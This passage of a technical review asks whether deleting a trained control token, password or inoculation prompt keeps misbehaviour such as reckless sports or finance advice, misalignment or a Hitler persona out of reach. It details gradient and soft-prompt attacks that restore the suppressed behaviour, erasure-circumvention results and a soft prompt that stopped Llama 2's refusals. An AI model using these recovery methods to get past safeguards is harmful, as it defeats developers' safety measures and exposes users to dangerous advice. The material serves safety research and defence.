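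| Sports models | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, trained token | 7.9 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Isolation, copy of "thing" | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Isolation that 95% of typed prompts stay below | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Extent, trained token | 31% | 77% | 47% |
| Extent, copy of "thing" | 83% | 128% | 110% |
| Extent that 95% of typed prompts stay above | 98% | 92% | 111% |

The trained token lay outside the range of the typed text on every model, and in all 12 runs on sports and finance. Gemma had the smallest margin in this table and was also the model on which the coach persona worked.

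Most of this separation came from fine-tuning. When the researchers attached the trained rows to the original models, typed prompts went at least as far along the token's direction as the token itself, and on Gemma and OLMo the token's state was no more isolated than an ordinary prompt's. A developer can't tell whether a token is safe to delete from its embedding row's distance to those of real words. OLMo's trained row stayed close to "thing", with a cosine similarity of about 0.77, yet its internal state ended up the most isolated of the three.

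Separating the token's state also isn't enough to prevent typed recovery. The state was well separated on the sycophancy task, but NIP failed there because the models agreed with users by default. Africa and Holmes suggest that separation is necessary, since no model they measured resisted typed recovery without it. The evidence is limited, because only two of the models trained with NIP lacked separation, both on the harassment task.

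The choice of prompts is a larger weakness in the evidence. A thousand single tokens and a few dozen phrases are a tiny sample of what a user could type, and random tokens are especially unrepresentative of what someone determined to bring the behaviour back would try.

### Letting a computer write the prompt

Africa and Holmes then used the model to find strings similar to ⟨z⟩. Some were words that became more likely after a reckless answer than after a safe one. Others had internal states near the token's, or lay far along its direction, and the rest were the nearest neighbours of its row in the embedding table. None brought the trait back on Qwen or Gemma, although Qwen's list included "reckless" and "dangerous". On OLMo's sports model, three prompts did. The most effective, the role-play request for a safety video, raised danger by 0.17. The other two simply asked for a reckless or a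 dangerous answer.

The strongest attack used gradients. The researchers ran greedy coordinate gradient search, which starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps single tokens, using the gradient to choose promising replacements. They allowed only characters on an ordinary keyboard and checked that each string would turn back into the same tokens when typed. For a system prompt s, the search tried to increase

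log p(reckless opening | s, x) − log p(safe opening | s, x)

averaged over several requests x, so that the resulting prompt would work on many questions. They searched separately on the base model, the English-label model and the NIP model, and then tried all three prompts on each. The table gives the highest share of answers that were both dangerous and believable.

| Believable dangerous answers | Base model | English label | NIP |
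|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Sports, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Sports, OLMo | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Finance, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Finance, Gemma | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Finance, OLMo | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Deleting the token gave hardly any protection against this attack on Gemma and roughly halved its success on OLMo. On Qwen, the attack mostly failed after the token was deleted, but the sports result is weak evidence because the attack barely worked on the model with an English label either. The finance result is more convincing, since the attack reached 0.69 on the model with an English label and only 0.06 on the one with a deleted token. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run.

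An attacker may not need the deployed model's own weights. On Gemma, prompts found on the English-label model produced believable dangerous answers from the NIP model 44% of the time on sports and 41% on finance. The English-label model was trained from the same base on the same examples as the NIP model. An outsider would have to build a similar model first, but once someone has found a working prompt, anyone can type it.

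All 18 prompts contained recognisable fragments asking for wrong or misleading advice, surrounded by gibberish. They brought the model no closer to the token's state than ordinary typed prompts did. On Gemma sports, the prompt found on the NIP model went 84% of the way along the token's direction, while a plain four-word request for a lie went 89%. The attack had found the other route described in the first section, which is to directly ask a model that can still write reckless advice. Under such prompts, a model whose developer had deleted the parameters that absorbed the harmful examples gave believable dangerous advice at most 2.5% of the time.

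Typed text can therefore bring the behaviour back, though as far as anyone has tested, it can't reproduce the token's state. The claim that the state is unreachable still needs some caution. The search rewarded reckless answers, so if a blunt request was enough to get them, there was no added reward for approaching the token's state. Nobody has yet reported a search for text that minimises the distance to h_z, which would test the geometric claim much better than a thousand random words. It would need the deleted row, or a good estimate of the state that row produces, so the developer is in the best position to run it.

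Africa and Holmes expect an ordinary input filter to catch these prompts easily, because they are garbled or ask openly for bad advice. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the coach persona that worked on Gemma was a fluent sentence.

### When the label shares words with ordinary prompts

Much more typeable text lies close to an English label. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the insecure-code experiment from the previous section, using GPT-4.1 and the same label. They found that even harmless system prompts, such as one telling the model to be honest and direct, brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that appears only when the context resembles something in the training.

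Another experiment used training data with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, the inoculated model almost never answered "Hitler" when asked its name, while a model trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated model answered "Hitler" nearly every time. On some models, a request to be funny when role-playing also brought the behaviour back, as did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs. With the request to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of their answers. When the model was trained with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close variants of that prompt brought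 the behaviour back.

A developer who wanted to block the trigger would therefore have to block its opposite too, along with prompts that share a few of its words. A lone token has no words to share, which is one advantage of NIP. But another prompt can still match its length, as the letter z did when it unlocked the random token on Qwen.

Some kinds of training weaken the effect. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The original label still did so in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written-out reasoning reduced its misalignment rate under the label from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning accounted for only part of this drop, since training on the same answers without it reduced the rate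 to 6.3%. The effect also depends on the model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721, in line with the low rate the original researchers had seen on that model.

Typed text can bring the behaviour back even when the trigger is a new token, if the token's training surrounds it with English. When O'Brien and colleagues left out their quarantine token and wrote in ordinary text that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", misaligned answers to questions like those in the training data rose from 21% to 51%, about the rate without the protective training. The rate was 43% with "simulation" and 38% with "sandbox". None of these words caused misaligned answers to such questions before the risky-advice training, so the model had learned to respond to them along with the token.

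In the models trained by reinforcement learning, saying that the assistant was *not* in the token's mode often triggered misalignment too, though this varied a lot between runs. The researchers also made those models follow detailed formatting instructions while giving risky advice. Afterwards, adding formatting instructions to a question made misaligned answers more common, even without any mention of quarantine.

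### Forbidden passwords

Adding a password to an English label can limit who is able to use it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models under a label stating that the trait appears only when a certain nonsense word, the password, is present. They also included clean examples under the same label with a wrong password or none. The provider could then remove the password from unauthorised users' messages.

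The lock looked fairly strong in its developers' own tests. Across six models and traits, the correct password gave trait scores of 70 to 97 out of 100, while the most effective alternative (out of nine wrong passwords, three altered spellings and no password) gave 7 to 40. The developers didn't search for better prompts. The correct password with a neutral prompt still gave scores of 46 for sycophancy and 55 for dangerous medical advice, so the lock didn't fully require both parts.

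Africa and Holmes rebuilt the lock on their own models and got a less favourable result. Altered or wrong passwords raised danger by 0.14 to 0.55 above the base model, while look-alikes of NIP's token never raised it by more than 0.003. The groups disagree partly because one compared variants with the correct password and the other with an untouched model. On Qwen sports, putting brackets around the password raised danger by 0.30, well short of the correct password's 0.82, so both groups would say this partly opened the lock. The disagreement is real on Gemma, where the bracketed password raised danger by 0.55 and the correct one scored only 0.73.

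A filter that undid unusual spelling and blocked the password didn't stop typed text from bringing the behaviour back. Near-spellings of the password still worked on Qwen, and almost any variant worked on Gemma. On OLMo, the English clause worked without the password. OLMo's sports model scored 0.50 without the password and 0.65 with it, so training had barely made the behaviour depend on the password.

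The weakness is probably the sentence around the password, which is still an English request for the trait. Replacing the password with a special token doesn't remove that request. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this once, using a reserved token from Llama's vocabulary to control a poetic style. The model scored 74 with the token and up to 17 without it, almost the same as with the ordinary password (70 and 16).

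### Typing the real token, or a piece of a trigger

In Token Inoculation, typing the right token into a question was harmless even when the tokenizer still recognised it. Lee and colleagues' model refused 86.3% of hazardous biology questions with no token present. Refusals rose to 88.8% when a user typed the token into the question, and to 97.3% when the tokenizer didn't know the token and split the typed string into five ordinary pieces.

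The token's position probably explains this, since the model learned to respond to it directly before an answer, and a user's message comes earlier. The test supports only the conclusion that typing the token's name into a question doesn't help. Other text might still work, and the researchers tried no paraphrases or searches like those that worked against NIP on Gemma.

Experiments with planted backdoors suggest that models can respond to inexact triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used three methods to plant backdoors in two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, so that a trigger word made the models comply with harmful requests. For each method, they made ten alternative triggers by splitting the original by syllables or numbers of characters. The alternatives also elicited harmful answers, and the researchers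 concluded that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. Since the alternatives came from the original trigger, this is evidence that models respond to damaged triggers, but it doesn't show that unrelated words would work.

Li and colleagues also concluded that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but their figures only partly support this. With one of the three methods, moving the trigger from the start of the request to the end cut the success rate on Llama 2 from 66% to 18%. The result on fragments matters more to someone who has found a planted trigger, because neutralising the embedding row of one trigger word, as Jiang and colleagues did, may leave pieces of that word in the vocabulary that still set off the backdoor.

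## Can an attacker with the weights compute a replacement embedding?

Someone who runs the sports model on their own machine can search directly for a vector that makes the adapter respond as it did to the deleted row, so they don't need to find text that has the same effect as ⟨z⟩.

### What the deletion leaves behind

When Africa and Holmes put the row back into their sports models, the recklessness returned, which is the best evidence that there is something to find. They also measured how strongly each sports and finance model preferred a reckless answer to a safe one. With no system prompt, the fine-tuned models favoured the reckless answer 12 to 75 nats less than the base models did. Adding ⟨z⟩ moved the preference 32 to 72 nats towards recklessness. The models had learned to be more careful than the base models without ⟨z⟩ and much more reckless with it, and deleting the row does not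 undo either change.

Tests on Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, show a similar pattern inside models inoculated with ordinary sentences. Subtracting the original model's average activity from the misaligned model's gives a direction for misalignment. Removing it cuts the misaligned model's rate of bad answers from 24.9% to 3.9%. Models that went through the same training under an inoculation prompt show no sign of misalignment along this direction when the prompt is absent. When the prompt returns, they move about halfway from a model trained on correct medical advice towards the misaligned one. This happens even if the prompt was a neutral fact about Iceland, and restoring that prompt produced 22.6% misaligned answers, compared with 0.2% from the original model under the same prompt. However, the direction is only a rough measure of misalignment, because much of what it captures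 is medical fine-tuning in general. The harmless model trained on correct advice also lay 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one.

### The search, and why a solution exists

Let x₁, …, x_N be requests for sports advice and y₁, …, y_N reckless answers to them. The attacker puts a vector v where the system prompt would go and looks for the v that minimises

L(v) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | v, xᵢ)

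The probability comes from the released weights, which stay fixed. At each step, the attacker moves v slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

v ← v − η · ∇L(v)

where ∇L(v) is the gradient and η is a small step size. The result is a soft prompt of one vector. A longer soft prompt has several vectors, all adjusted at once.

The attacker reuses the half of the developer's training loss that made the reckless answers probable. The developer minimized it by adjusting the adapter with the token's embedding row fixed, whereas the attacker adjusts the row with the adapter fixed.

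We can be sure that a solution exists, because the deleted row e_z is itself one of the vectors the attacker could try. So

minᵥ L(v) ≤ L(e_z)

For example, if the deleted row gives an average loss of 60 nats per answer on the attacker's examples, then some vector gives 60 or less. Deleting the row doesn't change this, because the developer has released all the other weights that determine a vector's loss. The best vector could work better than the original.

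The argument applies to any model in which the developer wants ⟨z⟩ to keep working for trusted users. More training might make a substitute harder to find, but the original vector would still work for anyone who found it. The argument wouldn't apply if the developer had deleted the parameters that learned from the reckless examples, as in the method Africa and Holmes used for comparison. No vector is known to restore the trait after that deletion.

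### What the argument leaves open

Gradient descent may not find a good vector even when one exists. It follows the slope of the loss from its starting point and can get stuck at a vector that has little effect. The worst case for the attacker would be a model that responds to e_z but not to nearby vectors. The loss would then be almost flat everywhere else, and the attacker would have to find e_z largely by guessing.

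NIP's training doesn't aim for this, and the sports models probably don't behave this way. Random typed tokens reproduce part of the trained token's effect on internal activity. On Gemma's finance model, typing the English label moved the preference for reckless answers by as much as 22 nats, although typing "thing" or z moved it by only −5 to +3 nats. An attacker therefore seems to have some gradient to follow, at least from some starting points.

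On OLMo, the deleted row also stayed fairly close to the row for "thing", which is still in the vocabulary. Their cosine similarity is 0.77, so if they are equally long, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or 0.68, times their length. This is about half the distance between two unrelated rows. Yet typing "thing" leaves OLMo's danger score 0.11 below the base model's, so the model's behaviour changes completely somewhere between the two rows.

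Nobody has measured how closely a replacement embedding has to match the deleted one. Africa and Holmes trained several tokens for the same trait from different random seeds, so an easy test would be to insert one token's embedding into a model fine-tuned with another. If the trait came back, the set of working vectors would be large, and an attacker could find one by repeating the developer's training procedure.

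A successful search also might not have found a stand-in for ⟨z⟩. The search over typed text in the previous section found blunt requests for bad advice, and a search over vectors could find a vector with much the same meaning as those requests. To rule this out, the developer would have to check whether the vector puts the model in the same internal state that ⟨z⟩ does.

The vector may not be enough by itself, either. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used a reserved token as the password for a poetic style, and it worked well only alongside its English sentence. When an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt replaced the sentence, the style score fell from 74 to about 20. An attacker who recovered the vector would still need the sentence, though they could type it.

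No published experiment appears to have deleted a control token and then computed a replacement vector for it. Africa and Holmes searched only for typed prompts, but they expect attacks with access to the weights to succeed, partly because an attacker with that access could also undo the fine-tuning directly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried altered spellings of their reserved token but did not search over vectors. The attack's chances therefore have to be judged from experiments on other kinds of suppression.

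### Does gradient descent find working vectors?

Gradient descent can give a single vector a large effect on a frozen model's behaviour. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) describes training one embedding to replace a whole system prompt. One stage adjusts the embedding until the model can write out the original prompt from it. This alone did not reproduce the complex behaviour that the prompt had caused, so a further stage trains the embedding on behaviour directly. A vector can evidently contain a prompt's words without having all of its effects, so an attacker has reason to optimise for reckless answers rather than a description of recklessness.

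The closest parallel to a deleted token comes from image generators. These start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt whose words they look up as vectors. Developers have tried to erase concepts, such as a painter's style or a celebrity's face, so that the model no longer draws them. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They assumed an attacker who has the erased model's weights, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures online, but who doesn't change the weights. For most methods, the attack looks for a word vector v that minimises

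E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, v, t)‖²]

Here z_t is a compressed example picture with noise ε added, t is the noising stage, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise. The loss is low when v helps the model separate the concept from the noise. The attacker then uses v in a prompt like a new word. Pham and colleagues call this Concept Inversion.

| Share of generated images in which a classifier recognised the concept | Original model | After erasure | After the search |
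|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 77.9% | 9.9% | 57.9% |
| Two film stars | 90.9% | 8.2% | 67.1% |

The last two columns are averages over the seven methods. For painting styles, human judges rated how well the images matched the artist, using a five-point scale, and the average rating rose from 1.3 to 3.7.

Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods can be fully circumvented, which is a little too strong. Against one of them, Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered French horns and parachutes but failed almost completely on churches, chain saws and English springer spaniels. Two other methods steer the model away from the concept during image generation without changing the weights. The standard search didn't work against them until the researchers built the steering into the loss. A search can therefore fail because the attacker chose the wrong loss function, so one failure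 would not show that a deleted token is safe.

Pham and colleagues found that the search worked much worse for concepts that were rare or missing in the model's training data. This suggests that the search recovered erased concepts instead of creating them, and that the erased models still had most of what they needed to generate them. The vectors also worked on the original Stable Diffusion model, and the researchers infer that erasure had mainly moved the concept to different inputs.

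A deleted token should be easier to replace than an erased word in one respect. Deleting ⟨z⟩ doesn't change the sports model's weights, so one vector is known to work. Most of the erasure methods changed the weights so that the old word no longer worked, and nobody knew in advance that another vector would. But the token could be harder to replace in another respect. Stable Diffusion learned about Van Gogh from a large number of captioned pictures, and many different vectors make it draw in his style. The sports model learned to be reckless from 2,500 examples that all had the same vector in the system prompt, so the set of vectors that trigger this behavior may be much smaller.

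### Language models that had facts removed

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They placed the optimised vectors after each question and adjusted them until the model began with an agreeable opening that didn't contain the answer. They did this either separately for each question or once for all of them, in which case one set of vectors e had to minimise the average loss

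(1/N) · Σ L(F(xᵢ, e), yᵢ)

where F is the model, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is the opening it should produce.

The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the 55 questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. The best attack that read only the unlearned model's normal output raised its score to 25.5%. The score rose to 30.9% when the researchers also decoded text from the model's middle layers, which anyone with the weights can do.

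These figures make the attack look more powerful than it was. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any response it produced along the way contained the answer, while the figures for direct questions came from a single response. When they asked the unlearned model each question 100 times without an attack, but with sampling made more random, at least one response was correct for 27.8% of the questions, slightly more than the vectors achieved through the normal output. The experiment shows that the forgotten facts were still accessible, but it's weak evidence that soft prompts can recover facts that repeated questioning would not.

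Combining both approaches gave 38.2%, more than the original model's score on a single attempt. On a second benchmark, TOFU, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on made-up facts and then unlearned some of them. Under ordinary prompts, answers scored between 0.26 and 0.28 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The attacks raised this to between 0.49 and 0.54.

The same attack was much more effective at changing how a model behaves. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one soft prompt on 130 harmful requests and tried it on several hundred others. Llama 2 stopped refusing 93.6% of them. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, so some of the answers may have been useless. Still, restoring a way of answering is closer to the sports model's problem than recalling a character's name is.

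More recent evidence comes from model editing, in which a developer overwrites individual facts with a small change to the weights. After such an edit, a model might describe a quarterback as a midfielder. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for a soft prompt that restores the original answers. Their method, MEMENTO, puts the same few vectors in front of every question. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using five editing techniques and three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It restored 80.07% of the held-out facts on average, and at least 72% for every combination of model and technique.

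An answer counted as "restored" if the edited model's most likely next token with the soft prompt matched the one it gave before the edit, even if that original answer was wrong. The soft prompts also improved factual recall in unedited models, so not all of the effect comes from undoing edits. But the prompt can't have contained the answers to the test questions, because the researchers used the same prompt for all of them and had not trained it on those facts.

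Baser and colleagues also examined how the soft prompt works inside the model. An edit adds a small matrix to certain layers, and the matrix's effect depends on the activity that reaches it. In models edited with a technique called MEMIT, the soft prompt changed that activity so that the edit contributed 64 to 87% less. This can't be the whole explanation, because the contribution fell by about as much for facts the soft prompt didn't recover. MEMENTO's vectors mostly had to keep an edit from taking effect, whereas a replacement for ⟨z⟩ would have to activate a change that the adapter normally keeps dormant. MEMENTO's success is therefore only indirect evidence that an attacker could compute such a replacement.

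### How many vectors, how much data and how much computing

The number of vectors mattered a lot in MEMENTO. The table shows the share of facts restored in models edited with MEMIT.

| Vectors in the soft prompt | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 54% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| 16 | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| 64 | 77% | 72% | 58% |

Schwinn and colleagues found the reverse. Either one or five vectors recovered 25.5% of the Harry Potter answers, while 20 recovered only 16.4%. They think longer soft prompts became too specialised in producing the agreeable opening. They had far fewer questions than Baser and colleagues had facts, which may explain why extra vectors hurt sooner. One vector is known to be enough for a deleted token, but an attacker might find it easier to get the same effect with two or more.

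The attacker also needs a target for the optimisation. For the sports model, this means examples of reckless advice, which are easy to write or generate. A behaviour that the attacker knows nothing about would be harder to target. However, some attacks don't need examples of the hidden content. Schwinn and colleagues used openings that revealed none of it, and when they optimised the vectors on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, the attack recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

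MEMENTO assumed a better-equipped attacker. Its loss combines four terms:

L = L_rec + λ₁ · L_pref + λ₂ · L_flu + λ₃ · L_dist

The recovery term L_rec makes the original answer more probable, and L_pref makes it more probable than the edited one. L_flu penalises changes to the model's output on unrelated text. L_dist pulls the edited model's predictions towards those of the model before the edit, so it requires a copy of that earlier model. The λs weight the added terms.

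An attacker without the old model would recover almost as much. When Baser and colleagues dropped L_dist, recovery went from 79% to 80% on GPT2-XL, from 80% to 75.5% on GPT-J and from 84% to 82.5% on Llama 3. The model's handling of ordinary text suffered more. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 1.07 to 1.60 times its normal level on Llama 3 and from 1.74 to 7.31 times on GPT2-XL. Even with L_rec alone, recovery stayed between 74.5% and 82%. The attacker would still need the original answers to the training facts, but for well-known facts those are public.

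None of this takes enough computing to stop an attacker. Training MEMENTO's soft prompt took 0.5 to 1.6 hours on one high-end graphics card, including the time to make the edits. In the experiments on refusals, 30 steps of soft-prompt training matched 50 steps of fine-tuning and needed a quarter of the memory. The sports models are about four times as large as the biggest model in the MEMENTO tests, so a similar search on them would probably take hours.

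### Making a replacement harder to find

Since Concept Inversion, some erasure methods for image generators have built such searches into the erasure itself. *VisualErase* (2026) describes several of them. One, STEREO, searches for tokens that bring the concept back, trains the model not to respond to them, and then repeats both steps. These methods resist text-based attacks better than earlier ones, but they still focus on prompts and embeddings linked to the concept, and newer attacks recover erased images without any text. According to *TINA* (2026), most erasure methods still cut the link between words and images and leave the model's visual knowledge intact.

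A different response is to make the erasure independent of the input. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tuned a copy of the model to draw the unwanted concept without any prompt. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is called a task vector. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the original:

θ′ = θ − α · (θ_copy − θ)

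where θ stands for the original weights and α sets the strength of the edit. No prompt appears in the formula, so the edit isn't aimed at particular words.

To test the idea, they built a toy generator of handwritten digits whose prompts were lists of only eight numbers, few enough to try every combination on a grid. One version of the generator had learned to draw other digits when given the prompt for zero. They tried five values for each number, or 390,625 prompts in all, and found some that made this version draw a zero with very high probability. After the task-vector edit, even the best prompts on the grid did much worse. An exhaustive check like this would settle the question for a deleted token, but it's impossible with 5,000 numbers.

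On Stable Diffusion, the result depended on α, the strength of the edit. At a moderate strength, the model stopped drawing in Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him, so it would have passed a test that used only his name, but Concept Inversion still recovered the style. At a higher strength, Concept Inversion no longer recovered it. The stronger edit can also damage the model's images of unrelated things, although editing only some of the layers reduced the harm. To choose α, the researchers collected 100 different vectors that made the original model draw the concept. They generated an image with the edited model from each vector and from the concept's name, and scored the edit by the image that most resembled the concept, so one vector that still worked was enough for a bad score.

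Evaluations have begun to include learned embeddings. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests erased models with them as well as with typed prompts. Some of the embeddings come from a search on the erased model itself, and others come from elsewhere. Passing these tests would show only that the erasure resists attacks on the input. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model, and Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *Erased or Dormant?* that light fine-tuning often brings erased concepts back.

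A developer could adapt the STEREO approach to a control token by searching for replacement vectors and training the model to give sensible advice in response to each. If no trusted user needs the trait, the developer can include ⟨z⟩ itself in that training. The existence argument then no longer applies, because the only vector known to work has stopped working. If trusted users do need the trait, the developer has to train the model to ignore every substitute while still responding to the original. An attacker with the weights could instead add a vector to the residual stream at a later layer, where training against substitute embeddings might offer no protection.

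## Did the attack recover the behaviour or teach it?

Suppose an attacker computes a vector that makes the sports model reckless again. The vector may have activated the recklessness that training tied to ⟨z⟩. Or it may have induced recklessness directly, much as a written request for bad advice does, in which case it would work about as well on a model that was never trained on the reckless examples.

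Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that soft prompts can't show whether an attack recovered a behaviour or taught it, because they can make a model produce almost any text.

### Extracting facts from a model that never knew them

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They compared nine versions of each model. One was the original model, and another was fine-tuned on the facts. The other seven were fine-tuned on the facts and then each put through a different unlearning method.

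For each question x with correct answer c, the researchers placed soft tokens s after the question and adjusted them to maximise P(c | x, s). If 3,000 steps did not produce the answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. A model's score is the average number of soft tokens needed, over all questions and five runs of each. A model from which the answers had actually been removed should need more soft tokens than one that still stored them.

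| Soft tokens needed (average ± standard deviation) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Fine-tuned on the facts | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| Unlearned (range of seven averages) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The most important evidence here comes from the untouched Llama 2, which came out before TOFU and so can't have known its facts. Extracting them from it was still barely harder than extracting them from a model trained on them. With up to 10,000 steps allowed, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

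They compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a model's average, s its standard deviation and n the number of measurements. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true averages were equal, and researchers usually treat a gap as real when p is below 0.05. The lowest p-value, 0.509, came from comparing the fine-tuned Llama 2 (2.95) with a version that had learned to refuse questions about the facts (3.40).

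This test did not detect a difference, but it was too small to rule one out. If both models had the same number of measurements, the reported figures imply about 46 for each and a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly −0.9 to +1.8 soft tokens. Unlearning could therefore have made the answers 60% harder to extract without this test detecting it. Showing that the two averages agree to within half a token would have required more than 300 measurements per model, even if the averages had come out identical.

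The objection holds even without exact equality. If an attack can extract facts from a model that never had them, its success on an unlearned model is not evidence that the facts survived.

The Harry Potter half of the study is less useful because it had no comparison model without the knowledge. The unlearned Llama 2 needed 4.1 to 6.5 soft tokens, depending on the question format. Llama 3, the comparison model, needed 5.6, but it surely knows the books.

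### How much fits into one vector

Chen and colleagues also had the models produce strings of characters drawn at random from 94 printable symbols, which no model could have learned in training. One soft token was enough to force all five of the 150-character strings they tried, and ten soft tokens forced more than 400 characters. Some searches failed and had to be restarted, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

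This is less surprising given how much an embedding can store. A random choice among 94 symbols carries log₂ 94, or about 6.55 bits, while an embedding in these models typically takes 65,536 bits to store (4,096 numbers at 16 bits each).

150 × 6.55 ≈ 983 bits in the string

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits in the vector

The vector could store the string 66 times over.

A model can't use all of that space. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov et al., 2025) measured how much it can use by fitting one vector to one text at a time, with the model's weights frozen. From a single vector, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a novel, or 792 tokens of random words. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so it wasn't reciting memorised text. By the paper's estimate, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, 7% of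 its theoretical capacity but still five times the amount needed for the random string.

The TOFU answers are all shorter than 150 characters, so a vector fitted to one answer can contain it. An attacker gains little from such a vector because computing it requires the answer, though Chen and colleagues warn that part of the answer may be enough. The bigger danger is that an auditor, who has the answers, mistakes the result for recovery.

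In their survey of unlearning, Ren and colleagues accept the critique and call soft-token attacks in general too powerful for this purpose. That conclusion is too broad, because the problem arises when researchers fit a prompt to the same answer they then count as recovered, and not every soft-prompt attack does this.

### Four controls

The most important control is to test a single prompt on items that weren't used to optimise it. A prompt can't contain an answer that wasn't in the optimisation data, unless that answer follows from others that were. For example, a vector fitted to 100 random strings contains no information about another random string.

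Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure of how much a model has learned that carries over to new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on training example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average loss on new examples after training. With 100 random yes-or-no labels, the sum is about 100 bits. The trained model's loss is still one bit per new label, so the measure is zero however well the model memorised the old ones. If the labels follow a rule, the sum might be 30 bits and the final loss 0.1 bits per label, so the model would have absorbed 30 − 100 × 0.1 = 20 bits.

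Donoway and colleagues use toy models to illustrate a weakness of held-out tests. One example can be enough to tell a model which of many rules to follow. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which kind of reply is wanted. A model can also pick up an answer format early in training and score better without knowing anything new. A prompt that works on held-out requests for reckless advice may therefore have supplied only the rule "be reckless", whereas if a prompt works on held-out facts, the facts very probably came from the model.

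To support a claim of recovery, researchers should therefore also run the same attack, with the same budget, on a model that never had the behaviour. For the sports model, this could be the base model or, better, a copy fine-tuned only on the sensible half of the data. They should first test the vector they already found, to see whether its effect depends on the reckless training, and then optimise a new one, to see how easily the other model can be led to the same behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues ran a simple version of this control by trying their typed quarantine prompts on the model before its risky-advice training, and the prompts had no effect.

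Limiting the prompt's size also helps. Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers can store about a million bits, whereas 16 typed tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 can store at most 272. If a typed prompt of that length restores hundreds of facts, it can't contain them all. But this control does little for short secrets, since two typed tokens can hold the 33 bits in a ten-digit phone number.

Finally, the researchers should run the attack on the model as it was before the deletion or unlearning. If the attack prompt improves that model too, part of the apparent recovery comes from better prompting.

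### Applying the controls

| Control | Chen and colleagues, TOFU | Schwinn and colleagues, Harry Potter | MEMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items left out of the optimisation | No, one prompt per answer | Yes | Yes |
| Model that never had the knowledge | Yes, the attack still worked | No | No |
| Size of prompt | Up to 16 vectors | 1 to 20 vectors | 16 vectors or 16 typed tokens |
| Original model under the same attack | Yes | No | Yes |

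Schwinn and colleagues avoided the problem Chen and colleagues describe by optimising towards openings that revealed no answers. Their universal vectors also worked on held-out questions. Vectors optimised on all the questions together had a success rate of 25.5% from the model's normal output, compared with 20% for vectors optimised on one question at a time. If the vectors had been storing answers, we would expect those optimised on single questions to do better.

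Lucky guesses are a more serious concern, since one correct response in 100 attempts counted as a success. The vectors seem to have helped. Among responses that began with the intended opening, 9.7% were correct, compared with 3.6% of responses from random sampling without an attack. But we don't know how many correct answers the attack would have got from a model that had never read about Harry Potter, and such a model is hard to find. This control would have been easy to run on TOFU, because the untouched Llama 2 was available.

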